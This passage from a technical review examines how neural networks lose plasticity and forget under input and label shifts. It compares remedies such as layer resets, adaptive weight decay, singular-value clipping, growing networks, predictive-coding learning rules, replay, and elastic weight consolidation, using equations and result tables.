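| 5 hidden layers, SELU units | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.5 |

With rectified units, resetting only the first hidden layer worked almost as well as resetting all of them. The comparison slightly favours resetting all layers, because Jučas chose the learning rate and replacement rate for that version and reused them for the others. First-layer resets stopped weights from growing throughout the network, while resets in later layers did not.

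This is consistent with the fact that changing only the first layer's weights can exactly undo a pixel permutation. The thesis didn't test label shifts, for which resets nearer the output might help more.

The location of the resets made almost no difference with tanh or SELU units, which don't die as rectified units do, and Jučas concludes that continual backpropagation does not reduce loss of plasticity in such networks. But Dohare and colleagues had found that, on their small problem with slowly changing bits, it worked with every activation function they tried. The two problems differ greatly in size, and neither result shows how well the method works in general.

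The table also shows that, with resets in all layers, the network with eight hidden layers made about 410 more mistakes per permutation than the one with two, although Jučas tuned the settings for each depth. The extra mistakes could come from slower recovery or from lower final accuracy.

### Adaptive weight decay

FADE (Forgetting through Adaptive Decay) is the adaptive weight decay in *Learning to Forget*. It gives each weight its own decay rate $\lambda_i$ and adjusts that rate during training. For a linear prediction with error $\delta$ (the target minus the prediction), the weight update is

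$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda_i)\,w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i, \qquad \lambda_i = e^{\gamma_i}$$

The algorithm adjusts $\gamma_i$ by gradient descent on the prediction error. For this, it needs to know how the current weight would differ if the decay rate had been slightly higher. It keeps a running estimate $g_i$ of that effect:

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \gamma_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,g_i, \qquad g_i \leftarrow g_i\left[1-\lambda_i-\alpha x_i^2\right]^+ - \lambda_i w_i$$

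Here $\theta$ is the learning rate for the decay rates, and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. When a weight is positive, more decay would have made it smaller, so $g_i$ is negative. If the network then predicts too low a value on an example with positive $x_i$, $\delta x_i g_i$ is negative and the algorithm reduces the decay. If the prediction is too high, the algorithm increases the decay.

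In a test with 20 inputs, only five affected the target, and one of those five changed the sign of its effect every 20 steps. FADE's decay rate settled at about 0.02 for the five relevant weights and about 0.9 for the rest, which kept the irrelevant weights close to zero.

The main test used EMNIST with 47 classes and shuffled all the labels every 2,500 images, for a total of 5 million images, or 2,000 permutations. FADE adjusted only the last layer. The next table shows the average online accuracy as mistakes per permutation.

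| Method | Online accuracy | Mistakes per 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.9% | 2,203 |
| Plain gradient descent | 25.8% | 1,855 |
| Gradient descent, fixed decay in all layers | 33.5% | 1,663 |
| AdamW | 37.2% | 1,570 |
| Gradient descent, limit on the size of each weight | 61.2% | 970 |
| Adam with FADE in the last layer | 75.0% | 625 |
| Gradient descent, fixed decay in the last layer only | 80.1% | 498 |
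| Gradient descent with FADE in the last layer | 80.7% | 483 |

Even a learner that sorted the characters perfectly into 47 groups would make about 43 mistakes on average while discovering each group's new label after a shuffle. Gradient descent with FADE averaged 483, so recovery after a typical label shuffle must have been fairly quick. But that average covers all 2,000 permutations, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage over plain gradient descent was present at the first shuffle and how much came from preventing a later decline.

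Most of the gain came from applying decay only to the last layer. Adapting the decay rates, as FADE does, prevented only 15 more mistakes per permutation than the best fixed rate, which was 0.001. At that rate, a weight that receives no other updates keeps about 8% of its value after 2,500 images, so most of the old association is gone by the time the labels change again. At a rate of 0.00001, the weight keeps about 98%. Fixed decay at this rate reached 53.1% accuracy, while FADE reached 75.0% when it started from the same rate. FADE's main benefit is that the experimenter doesn't need to know the right rate in advance.

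Decay can also erase knowledge that is still correct. In the version of the test with 24 unchanged classes, fixed decay in all layers reduced the accuracy of gradient descent from 73.5% to 69.4%. The best fixed decay applied only to the last layer gave 83.0%, close to FADE's 84.1%.

### Clipping singular values

Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, trace part of the decline to weight matrices that stretch their input far more in some directions than in others. A matrix's singular values measure this stretching. In a network that learned one set of random labels after another, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last.

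The same singular values scale the error signal on its way back to earlier layers. If a new task requires changes in directions that earlier tasks left with small singular values, the earlier layers receive only a weak signal in those directions.

Kastner and colleagues directly tested how uneven singular values affect learning speed. They gave new networks weight matrices with *d* equal singular values and made the rest 100,000 times smaller, keeping the overall size of each matrix constant. Networks with fewer large singular values needed more steps to learn a subset of MNIST perfectly. The experiment isolates this effect, but it uses artificial starting weights and a single task rather than a series of shifts.

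They also proved a lower bound on learning time for a two-layer linear network whose weight matrices keep a constant size. In the worst case, the bound grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, so each tenfold increase in the ratio adds only a fixed amount to the bound. The recovery time of the two-weight chain also grew with the logarithm of its imbalance.

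SingularClip keeps the ratio small. At regular intervals it decomposes each weight matrix and limits its singular values to a fixed range:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\rightarrow\; U\,\mathrm{clip}(\Sigma,\, 1/c,\, c)\,V^{\top}$$

With *c* = 2, every singular value ends up between 0.5 and 2, so the largest is at most 4 times the smallest. The result is the matrix within these limits that is closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This is meant to keep as much of the old learning as possible.

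Kastner and colleagues compared SingularClip with six alternatives on five series of tasks, including permuted MNIST with 10,000 images per task and three kinds of images with random labels. SingularClip had the highest online accuracy overall and lost little plasticity. It also beat periodic resets of the network. Since a reset network learns roughly as fast as one starting from scratch, this suggests that SingularClip can speed up learning as well as preserve plasticity. Clipping may leave the weights more evenly scaled than random ones, because a large square matrix of random weights usually has some singular values close to zero.

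The timing in these experiments favored SingularClip, because the clipping interval equaled the task length and each clip coincided with a change. In a stream with unannounced shifts, a clip could come long after a change or just before one. Testing the method with clips at other times would show how much it depends on this timing.

### Growing and elastic networks

Kong and Sutton's networks grow by adding hidden units at fixed intervals instead of repairing old ones. In the main experiment, they added one unit per permutation, and each permutation lasted 10,000 images.

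One version froze each unit's incoming weights when the network added the next unit. It lost plasticity, probably because the frozen features were of little use after the pixels moved. The growing networks that stayed accurate, described earlier, kept all their weights trainable. Their share of dead units still kept rising, so such a rise doesn't by itself cause a decline. The network needs enough working units, and new units can provide them. The direct connections from pixels to outputs may also help, because they can't die.

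A network that only grows needs ever more memory and computation. At the start of each task, the "elastic" version therefore removes units that appear dead on a random 5% of the new images. With one to three new units per task, it stayed accurate and settled at a compact size. Adding more units per task improved its accuracy but made it larger. Like SingularClip, it requires knowing when the task changes, and it also needs a sample of the new images before training on them.

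Growing and elastic networks both prevent a decline over many permutations. They probably have little effect on the first recovery, since one new unit arrives only after 6,500 of the first 10,000 images.

### Conflicting results for the same remedies

A remedy's results on one benchmark don't reliably predict its results on another, and studies can get different results even on the same benchmark. The table compares findings from Dohare and colleagues and *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* on three image benchmarks. In the last benchmark, the network learns five more classes of CIFAR-100 photographs at each stage while continuing to train on the old classes.

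| Benchmark and remedy | Dohare and colleagues | Spectral-collapse study |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, L2 regularization | Partly prevented the decline | Kept plasticity |
| Permuted MNIST, continual backpropagation | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity |
| Continual ImageNet, L2 regularization | Kept plasticity | Lost plasticity |
| Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity |
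| Growing CIFAR-100, L2 regularization | Lost plasticity | Kept plasticity |
| Growing CIFAR-100, continual backpropagation | Kept plasticity | Lost plasticity |

Differences in tuning may explain some of these conflicts. The preprint by Dohare and colleagues reports that L2 regularization helps only within a narrow range of strengths and can make the decline worse outside that range. The type of network also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, L2 regularization kept an 18-layer residual network almost perfectly accurate on CIFAR-10 images with changing random labels, but a four-layer network on MNIST images, also with changing random labels, declined as quickly with it as without it.

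## Do learning rules other than backpropagation recover faster?

Most of the networks described so far learned by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, which passes the output error backwards through the layers. Networks trained with two other learning rules, both based on predictive coding, a theory of the brain, recovered faster than those trained with backpropagation when experimenters reshuffled some of the labels. These networks were small, and neither experiment changed the inputs.

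### Settling before learning

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes a learning rule called prospective configuration. The network first adjusts its activities until they fit the correct answer better. It then changes its weights so that it will produce similar activities unaided next time. Backpropagation, by contrast, leaves the activities as they are while it computes the weight changes.

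Let $x_l$ be the activities of layer *l*, $W_l$ the weights leading into it, and *f* the activation function. The error of a layer is the difference between its activities and those that the previous layer predicts:

$$\epsilon_l = x_l - W_l f(x_{l-1}), \qquad E = \frac12\sum_l \lVert\epsilon_l\rVert^2$$

The total *E* is called the energy. During training, the algorithm holds the input layer at the image and the output layer at the correct label. The hidden activities then move to reduce the energy:

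$$\Delta x_l = \gamma\left(-\epsilon_l + f'(x_l)\odot W_{l+1}^{\top}\epsilon_{l+1}\right)$$

The first term pulls a layer towards the previous layer's prediction, and the second pulls it towards activities that predict the next layer better. Song and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and allowed up to 128 of these steps, though most runs stopped after about 60. The weights then change once:

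$$\Delta W_l = \alpha\,\epsilon_l\, f(x_{l-1})^{\top}$$

With the same weights, this network makes the same predictions as an ordinary one, so the two rules can compete on equal terms.

Suppose an animal sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon, but one day it smells the salmon and hears nothing. A simple network for this task has one input for the sight of the river, one linear hidden unit, and two outputs for the sound and the smell. Every weight is 1. With an input of 1, both outputs are 1, but the sound output should now be 0. Backpropagation reduces the weight from the hidden unit to the sound output, but it also reduces the weight from the input to the hidden unit, which lowers the smell output too. Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity first settles from 1 to 2/3, and then the weights change. At 2/3, the smell output would be too low, so the update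 increases the weight from the hidden unit to the smell output to compensate.

| After one small update | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the sound output, divided by $\alpha$ | −2 | −0.78 |
| Change in the smell output, divided by $\alpha$ | −1 | −0.11 |
| Target alignment | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Target alignment measures how directly an update moves the output towards its target. If *r* is the target minus the prediction and $\Delta\hat y$ is the change in the prediction, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

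$$\text{target alignment} = \frac{r^{\top}\Delta\hat y}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\hat y\rVert}$$

Song and colleagues measured target alignment, which equals 1 when the output moves straight towards the target. In randomly initialised linear networks with up to 25 layers, target alignment fell with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under prospective configuration.

### Why settling straightens the path

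Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, explain the difference for deep linear networks. Let $M_l$ be the product of all the weight matrices after layer *l*, multiplied by its own transpose. For the last layer, it is the identity matrix. A small update by backpropagation changes the prediction by

$$\Delta\hat y = \alpha\sum_l \lVert\hat x_{l-1}\rVert^2\, M_l\, r$$

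where $\hat x$ are the activities before settling. Each $M_l$ can turn *r* in a different direction. With predictive coding, the change is

$$\Delta\hat y = \alpha\sum_l \left(x^{*}_{l-1}\cdot\hat x_{l-1}\right) M_l\, S^{-1} r, \qquad S = \sum_l M_l$$

where $x^*$ are the settled activities. If the dot product in brackets is the same for every layer, the sum of the $M_l$ cancels $S^{-1}$ and the output moves straight towards its target.

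The theory predicts the largest advantage in deep, narrow and already trained networks, where the $M_l$ distort *r* most. An abrupt shift always comes after the network has been trained, so the prediction about trained networks applies directly to recovery.

Settling also changes what happens to the balanced two-weight chain that cannot reverse its output under backpropagation. With *a* as the first weight, *b* as the second and a target of −1, fully settled predictive coding gives

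$$\epsilon = \frac{-1-ab}{1+b^2}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = b\,\epsilon, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (a+b\,\epsilon)\,\epsilon$$

When both weights start at 1, *a* starts to fall immediately while *b* initially stays the same, so they don't shrink to zero together. The output reaches −0.9 after about 4.5 units of time, compared with 3.0 for a single weight trained by gradient descent. The saddle point still exists, but a chain now reaches it only if *a* starts larger than *b* by a particular amount.

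High target alignment doesn't guarantee fast recovery. Oliviers and colleagues prove that dividing each layer's learning rate by its dot product makes the alignment exactly 1 for a single example. In the river network, this means multiplying the output layer's rate by 1.5. But when they trained linear networks one example at a time, this correction hardly sped up early learning. Standard predictive coding still learned faster than backpropagation, so part of its advantage must come from something other than perfect alignment.

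Target alignment also doesn't measure forgetting, because it is computed only on the example that the network is currently learning. A network with no hidden layer always has an alignment of 1, but it can still forget, because an update on image *x* changes its output on an old image *x′* by $\alpha\,(x\cdot x')\,r$. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish interference within one association from interference between associations.

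More settling isn't always better either. In the river network, Oliviers and colleagues found higher alignment after fewer settling steps. This was because the hidden unit had barely moved, so the update mostly changed the last layer, which is the only layer that has to change after a label swap.

### Reshuffling half of the labels

Song and colleagues tested adaptation on Fashion MNIST with a four-layer network that had 32 units in each hidden layer. They first trained it by backpropagation, then continued with one of the two rules. Every 64 epochs, they chose five of the ten outputs and shuffled their labels. Each run lasted 3,000 epochs, enough for 47 shuffles including one at the start. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

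With the best learning rate for each rule, prospective configuration had a much lower average test error than backpropagation. The paper calls the difference particularly large, but it only plots the errors. The only test error given in its methods section is about 0.12, for networks of this size in ordinary training. A shuffle changes four labels on average, which would raise a test error of 0.12 to about 0.47.

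The experiment tests the network too rarely to measure recovery in a stream. Each epoch contains 60,000 images and 1,875 updates, and the first test after a shuffle comes at the end of an epoch, whereas Smith's spiking network had settled within 12,000 images of a label change. The average error also combines the speed of recovery with the final accuracy and any decline over the 47 changes.

Another of their experiments is closer to online learning. A network alternated between two sets of five clothing classes, training for four updates on one set and then four on the other, for 84 updates in all. Each update used a batch of 32 images, so the network saw only 128 images between switches. Both sets used the same five outputs, so each switch also changed which class each output stood for. Prospective configuration forgot less of the set it wasn't training on than backpropagation did, and relearned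 the current set better.

The backpropagation baselines had well-tuned learning rates but were otherwise basic. Neither reshuffling study compared its method with backpropagation plus any of the known remedies for repeated label changes. This matters because even a simple remedy can have a very large effect, as last-layer weight decay did in the *Learning to Forget* experiments.

Separate errors for the shuffled and unshuffled classes would also help explain the benefit of prospective configuration. It might learn the new labels faster, or it might do less damage to the five classes that keep their labels. If the benefit comes mostly from doing less damage, it would shrink when every label changes.

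### The conflict over depth

Song and colleagues also trained networks with 1 to 15 layers on 600 Fashion MNIST images, 60 from each class. They tried 13 learning rates from 0.000005 to 5 for each rule at each depth, with three random seeds. In the 15-layer network, test error fell faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, and the gap between the two widened with depth. The deepest networks still took longer to train with either rule.

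The labels never changed in this experiment, so it measured learning from random weights, not recovery. It also repeated a tiny data set for 64 epochs, or about 1,200 updates.

In larger tests, depth had the opposite effect. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules on convolutional networks. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with squared error as the loss.

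| Network | Standard predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| VGG-7 | 81.9 | 89.9 |
| VGG-9 | 75.3 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 93.2 |

Other versions of predictive coding did better, and the best roughly matched backpropagation in networks of up to seven layers. In the 18-layer network, the best version reached only 70.4%.

Much of the problem seems to come from the settling. It starts with all of the error in the output layer, and small steps carry very little of that error back to the early layers. In a three-layer network with $\gamma = 0.01$, Pinchetti and colleagues found about a million times less energy in the first hidden layer than in the last layer. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 evened out the energy but lowered accuracy. The equations of Oliviers and colleagues assume full settling, so they don't describe a deep network that stops settling early.

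The two results need not contradict each other, because a rule could reduce error faster but reach a lower final accuracy. Song and colleagues measured how quickly error fell on a small data set, while Pinchetti and colleagues measured the accuracy that larger networks eventually reached. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports a version of predictive coding that rescales the errors in different layers and changes how the weights update. This version performs comparably to backpropagation in VGG networks with 5, 7 and 10 layers.

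### Precision and hierarchical Gaussian filters

Standard predictive coding weights every error equally. A hierarchical Gaussian filter also tracks precision, the inverse of the variance, as a measure of certainty about each activity. In *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) built deep networks from these filters.

Take a hidden unit *h* that predicts one unit *o* in the next layer through a weight *w*. Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ be a unit's predicted activity and precision, *g* the activation function, and $\delta$ the prediction error at *o*. The hidden unit updates its precision and activity in one step:

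$$\pi_h = \hat\pi_h + \hat\pi_o\,(w g')^2, \qquad \mu_h = \hat\mu_h + \frac{\hat\pi_o\, w g'}{\pi_h}\,\delta$$

If $wg' = 1$ and both predicted precisions are 1, the hidden activity moves by half the error. If the hidden unit's predicted precision is 9, it moves by only a tenth. This is the same trade-off as in the Kalman filter. The weight then changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\pi_o\,\delta\, g(\mu_h)$$

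so precision also scales the learning rate of each connection. One sweep through the layers replaces the dozens of settling steps.

To test label changes, Baskakovs and colleagues trained each network on 6,000 Fashion MNIST images for 64 epochs, then ran 3,000 iterations of 120 training images each. Every 64 iterations, or 7,680 images, they randomly permuted the labels of classes 5 to 9 and left classes 0 to 4 unchanged. They tested on 1,000 images in every iteration, often enough to show the course of each recovery.

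The paper averages error curves, aligned at each change, over about 47 changes and three random seeds. The hierarchical Gaussian filter recovered faster than both backpropagation and standard predictive coding, and had a lower error between changes. This is the most direct evidence that a different learning rule can speed up recovery from a label shift. However, the paper gives no recovery times, and all the changes in a run happened to the same network, so there are only three independent runs per method.

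The tuning was also limited. Baskakovs and colleagues tried three learning rates for backpropagation, spaced tenfold apart, and four for their own method, spaced more closely. For each method, they chose the rate with the best test accuracy. Batch size may also confound the comparison. They report using single examples in the online test and batches of 64 for backpropagation in the main comparison, but they don't report a batch size for the label changes. If the batches were also 64, backpropagation would make only two updates per iteration, while the filter, which processes images one at a time, would make 120.

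The experimenters had switched off the part of the model that adjusts precision in response to errors, and precision in the hidden layers instead built up towards a level set by the network's structure. The filter's quick recovery therefore can't be explained by surprising labels making it less certain and so raising its learning rate. When the experimenters switched on error-driven precision in a separate test with a synthetic spiral pattern, networks with fixed precision still did better at a depth of 16.

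In ordinary training on the full data set, the filter beat backpropagation when both used two hidden layers, scoring 88.0% to 89.2% against backpropagation's 86.3% to 89.0%. With eight hidden layers, the filter was about one percentage point behind, and standard predictive coding fell to between 59% and 78%. That drop fits the results of Pinchetti and colleagues better than those of Song and colleagues.

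### The cost of settling

Comparing learning rules by the number of examples they need to recover leaves out how much computation each example takes. In the implementation of Baskakovs and colleagues, standard predictive coding with 20 settling steps took about 20 times as long per example as backpropagation, and the hierarchical Gaussian filter took four to five times as long. With the faster software of Pinchetti and colleagues, predictive coding took only 7% longer than backpropagation in a small fully connected network, but still seven times as long in a seven-layer convolutional network.

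The extra time does no harm if new examples arrive slowly. If computing time is the limit, a fair test would give backpropagation the same amount, for instance by letting it make several updates on each example. Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, in which they updated the predictive coding weights at each of 16 settling steps and also gave backpropagation 16 updates per batch. Prospective configuration still reached a lower error, but that test involved no shift.

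### Gated linear networks

An older alternative uses no hidden features. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) introduced networks in which every unit in every layer directly predicts the final answer. They grew out of data-compression programs, which have to learn from a single pass through the data. *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (2020) extended the method from probabilities to Gaussian predictions.

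Each unit receives the predictions of the previous layer and combines them into its own probability *p* that the answer is yes:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = w_{c(x)}\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{previous}}), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The unit has several sets of weights, and the input image *x* determines which set it uses. Each gate checks which side of a fixed random boundary the image falls on, so four gates select one of 16 sets. Once the label *y* arrives (1 for yes, 0 for no), only the selected weights change:

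$$w_{c(x)} \leftarrow w_{c(x)} - \alpha\,(p-y)\,\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{previous}})$$

No error passes between layers. Given its inputs, each unit has a convex loss, so it faces no saddle point of its own.

In *Gated Linear Networks* (2021), Veness, Lattimore and colleagues tested forgetting on a sequence of eight pixel permutations of MNIST. They compared a gated linear network with an ordinary network trained with and without elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With a single pass through each task, the gated network learned new tasks and retained old ones better than either alternative, and it needed no signal when the task changed. Elastic weight consolidation did better only with ten passes per task.

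They attribute the retention to the gates. Images from different permutations fall on different sides of many gate boundaries and so use different weights. The gates should therefore give less protection with transposed digits, which overlap more with upright ones. They can't protect the old labels after a label swap, because the images, and therefore the selected weights, stay the same.

Even so, the design should limit the damage from a label swap. Veness and colleagues classify digits with ten separate networks, each of which answers yes or no for one digit. If the labels "zero" and "nine" are swapped, the correct answers for the other eight networks don't change. But the two affected networks have to relearn predictions throughout their layers, whereas an ordinary network could keep its features and change only its output weights. Veness and colleagues didn't test label swaps, so it is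 unknown whether a gated linear network would recover faster than a network trained by backpropagation.

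## How can a network adapt without losing what it knew?

If the labels "zero" and "nine" are swapped, the correct label for an image of a zero changes. A network that computes a fixed function of the image gives the same answer before and after the swap, so it must be wrong at one of those times. Transposing the images rarely causes this conflict, because an image usually shows whether it has been transposed. Methods that protect old knowledge can therefore work well after an input shift but do harm after a label shift.

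### A limit that no training method removes

He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, state the limit formally. The correct answer depends on the input *x* and on a hidden context *c*, such as the labelling currently in force:

$$y = f(x, c)$$

If two contexts require different answers to the same *x*, no single set of weights fits both, and the network must forget one of them unless it can infer the context *c*. They point out that most methods against forgetting assume one set of weights can fit everything seen so far.

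The conflict grows with the number of labels that change. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of images from before and after the shift, with no sign of which is which. A fixed function can get at most 90% right if the shift swapped the labels of two digits out of ten, and at most 50% if it exchanged odd and even labels, as in Smith's stream.

To do better, a learner needs somewhere to keep the answers that don't currently apply, and either a signal that identifies the context or recent labelled examples from which to infer it. A learner that has both sets of answers can infer the context from very few examples. Zeros and nines, the informative images, make up about a fifth of the digits, so the first one arrives within about five images on average. If the labels contain no errors and the learner recognises digits perfectly, one wrong prediction is enough to detect the swap. If 1% of labels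 are wrong at random and a swap happens once in 10,000 images, the odds of a swap are about 0.4 to 1 after the first surprising label and about 400 to 1 after the second.

When digits are transposed, the learner can often infer the context before it sees any label. A zero or an eight looks much the same either way, but its label is also the same, so mistaking the context does no harm. The contexts conflict only when a transposed digit of one class looks like an upright digit of another, which almost never happens with randomly permuted pixels.

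### The trade-off between old and new performance

Even when one network could perform both tasks, training it on the new one usually lowers its accuracy on the old one. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) measured this trade-off by training networks with two hidden layers on one pixel permutation of MNIST and then on another. They tested four activation functions, each with and without dropout, using 25 random settings for each combination. For every level of error on the old task, they plotted the lowest error on the new task that any of the 25 networks reached. These curves show when a method stays accurate on the old task only because it has hardly learned the new one.

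Dropout gave the best curves on this pair of tasks and on two other pairs, which used product reviews. This may be partly because dropout tends to work best in larger networks, which have more room for both tasks. The advantage doesn't extend to long streams. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment with hundreds of permutations, dropout worsened the decline in accuracy.

In the network with the lowest combined error on the two tasks, the first-layer weights did not change noticeably when it learned the second permutation, so the upper layers seem to have adapted to scrambled features. This may not be true of other networks, because Goodfellow and colleagues picked this one for doing well on both tasks, and a network that had rearranged its first layer would have forgotten the first task.

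An online learner could not copy this procedure, because it involved making many passes through each task, knowing when the task changed, and stopping training when the error on held-out data from both tasks no longer improved.

### Replay and outdated labels

Replay adds the loss on stored examples to the loss on current ones:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{current}} + \ell_{\text{replay}}$$

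After an input shift, the labels of the stored upright digits are still correct, so replay can help one network classify both the old and the shifted inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues note that small amounts of replay can be enough, because keeping a skill usually takes less training than learning it. Replay doesn't prevent the stability gap, a temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks when the network starts learning a new one.

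After a label swap, replay trains the network on the wrong answers. Suppose half of each update comes from new images and half from a random sample of everything seen so far, and let *q* be the share of that sample that predates the swap. Unless the network memorises individual images, the total loss on zeros is smallest when it gives the correct new label a probability of

$$p_{\text{nine}} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

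If the swap comes after 10,000 images, this probability is 0.55 after 1,000 new images and 0.75 after 10,000. The network would still choose the right label, but at first the margin would be so narrow that small errors could easily reverse its choice.

The learner can repair its memory by deleting old examples or changing their labels. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) takes the first approach. When a drift detector finds a shift, Adaptive Memory Realignment updates the stored examples, aiming to keep those that are still relevant. The paper argues against an earlier method that relabels old examples, because relabelling may not improve accuracy and the old examples take up memory.

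That objection is weaker for a clean label swap. If the learner exchanged the labels "zero" and "nine" on its stored images, all of them would be correct examples of the new rule, and it could retrain on thousands of images straight away. It would first have to work out which labels had changed. After a transposition, the stored labels are still right, so relabelling would be a mistake.

### Penalties on changing important weights

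Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that keeps no old images during later training. Elastic weight consolidation records each weight's value $a_i$ at the end of task A and estimates its importance $F_i$. It then trains on task B with the loss

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on task B alone, $w_i$ is the weight's current value and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The importance is the weight's Fisher information, an average of squared gradients that approximates how sharply the old loss rises when the weight moves. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiff if the weight matters to task A and slack if it doesn't. For example, a weight from a pixel that was black in every old image has no gradient and so no spring, and task B can use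 it freely.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on a series of pixel permutations. A network trained with plain gradient descent forgot the first one. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved it better but kept the network from learning the second one properly. Scaling the penalty by each weight's importance let the network retain the first and learn the second. When they permuted most of the image, the two tasks relied on largely different weights in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output.

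A label swap removes the solution that the springs are supposed to find. Take a single weight whose correct value jumps from 1 to −1, with squared-error loss. The inputs haven't changed, so the old and new losses are equally steep, and the total loss is smallest at

$$w = \frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda+1}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weight settles at 0, halfway between the old and new answers. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it settles at −0.82, close to the new answer, and with $\lambda = 10$, at 0.82, close to the old one. No value of $\lambda$ lets the weight match both answers.

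The method also requires a signal when the task changes, because it computes the importances at each switch from examples of the old task. If the shift were unannounced, the weights would already have moved by the time the learner detected it. Van de Ven and colleagues describe some later methods that avoid the separate calculation by estimating importance throughout training.

Elsayed and Mahmood designed a method for streams with unannounced shifts. Utility-based perturbed gradient descent measures how much the loss on the current example would rise if a weight *w* were set to zero. It approximates this utility from the first and second derivatives of the loss, *g* and *s*:

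$$U \approx -g\,w + \tfrac12\,s\,w^2$$

A running average of the utility, scaled to a number $\bar U$ between 0 and 1, then determines how far the weight moves:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(g + \xi)\,(1-\bar U)$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise that keeps the less useful weights changeable. The method slows changes to useful weights but does not stop them. With Elsayed and Mahmood's sigmoid scaling, the most useful weight still moves 27% of a full step, compared with 50% for a weight with zero utility.

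This protection has no fixed anchor, so it adjusts to a label swap. After the swap, a weight that supports the old answer increases the loss, so its utility turns negative and its steps get larger. That suits a permanent swap, but the network doesn't keep the old answers in case they return.

Functional regularization penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights. One version, learning without forgetting, stores no images. It trains the network to match the answers that a copy of the old network gives on the current images. If the labels for zeros and nines were swapped, this method would train the network to call the same image of a zero both "nine", its new label, and "zero", the old network's answer.

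### The price of retention in a simple circuit

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* tests penalties of this kind on two tasks that conflict completely. The circuit has two input voltages and one output voltage. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give an output of 1 and the input (0, 1) an output of 0, and task B reverses these outputs.

Kirchhoff's laws make the output a weighted average of the two inputs. However many resistors the circuit has, one number *p* between 0 and 1 therefore describes everything it does:

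$$\text{output} = p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_2, \qquad L_A = (1-p)^2, \qquad L_B = p^2$$

It follows that $\sqrt{L_A} + \sqrt{L_B} = 1$. In a representative run, the losses after training on B were 0.494 for A and 0.088 for B. Their square roots, 0.70 and 0.30, sum to 1, so the circuit forgot exactly as much of A as learning B required.

The next table shows results for two penalties on changes to the circuit's adjustable parameters, averaged over 20 circuits. Forgetting is the increase in the loss on A.

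| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Forgetting of A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.257 | 0.192 |
| Equal for all parameters | 1 | 0.192 | 0.245 |
| Equal for all parameters | 10 | 0.036 | 0.456 |
| Weighted by importance | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.272 |
| Weighted by importance | 1 | 0.036 | 0.458 |

Weighting the penalty by importance achieves the same retention with a smaller $\lambda$, but it impairs learning of task B just as much. No penalty could improve this trade-off, because *p* is the circuit's only adjustable parameter.

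The conflict doesn't explain why the circuit didn't fully recover when task A returned. *p* was 0.70 after the first visit to A, 0.41 after B and 0.66 after the second visit. The paper suggests that the outcome depends on the path the parameters have taken. But the baseline experiments used only 300 steps per task, too few to finish learning either one. In a separate test with circuits of the same size, 3,000 steps reduced the loss on B from 0.195 to 0.013, so longer retraining might have closed the gap.

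### Several models in one set of weights

A network can keep conflicting answers if it stores more than one model and uses a key to select between them. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, store all the models in the same weights. In the simplest version, the key *c*(*k*) for task *k* is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer. The layer multiplies its input by the key before applying the shared weights:

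$$y = W\,(c(k)\odot x)$$

To store $W_1$ for task 1 and $W_2$ for task 2, the layer adds them together after multiplying the columns of each by the matching key. Using the first key then gives

$$y = W_1x + W_2\,(c(2)\odot c(1)\odot x)$$

The first term is the output task 1 needs. The second is interference from the other model, most of which cancels because its signs are random. With *K* models of similar size and *M* inputs, the typical interference is about $\sqrt{(K-1)/M}$ of the largest output such weights could produce. For 50 models, that is 62% with 128 inputs and 15% with 2,048, so wide layers can hold many more models.

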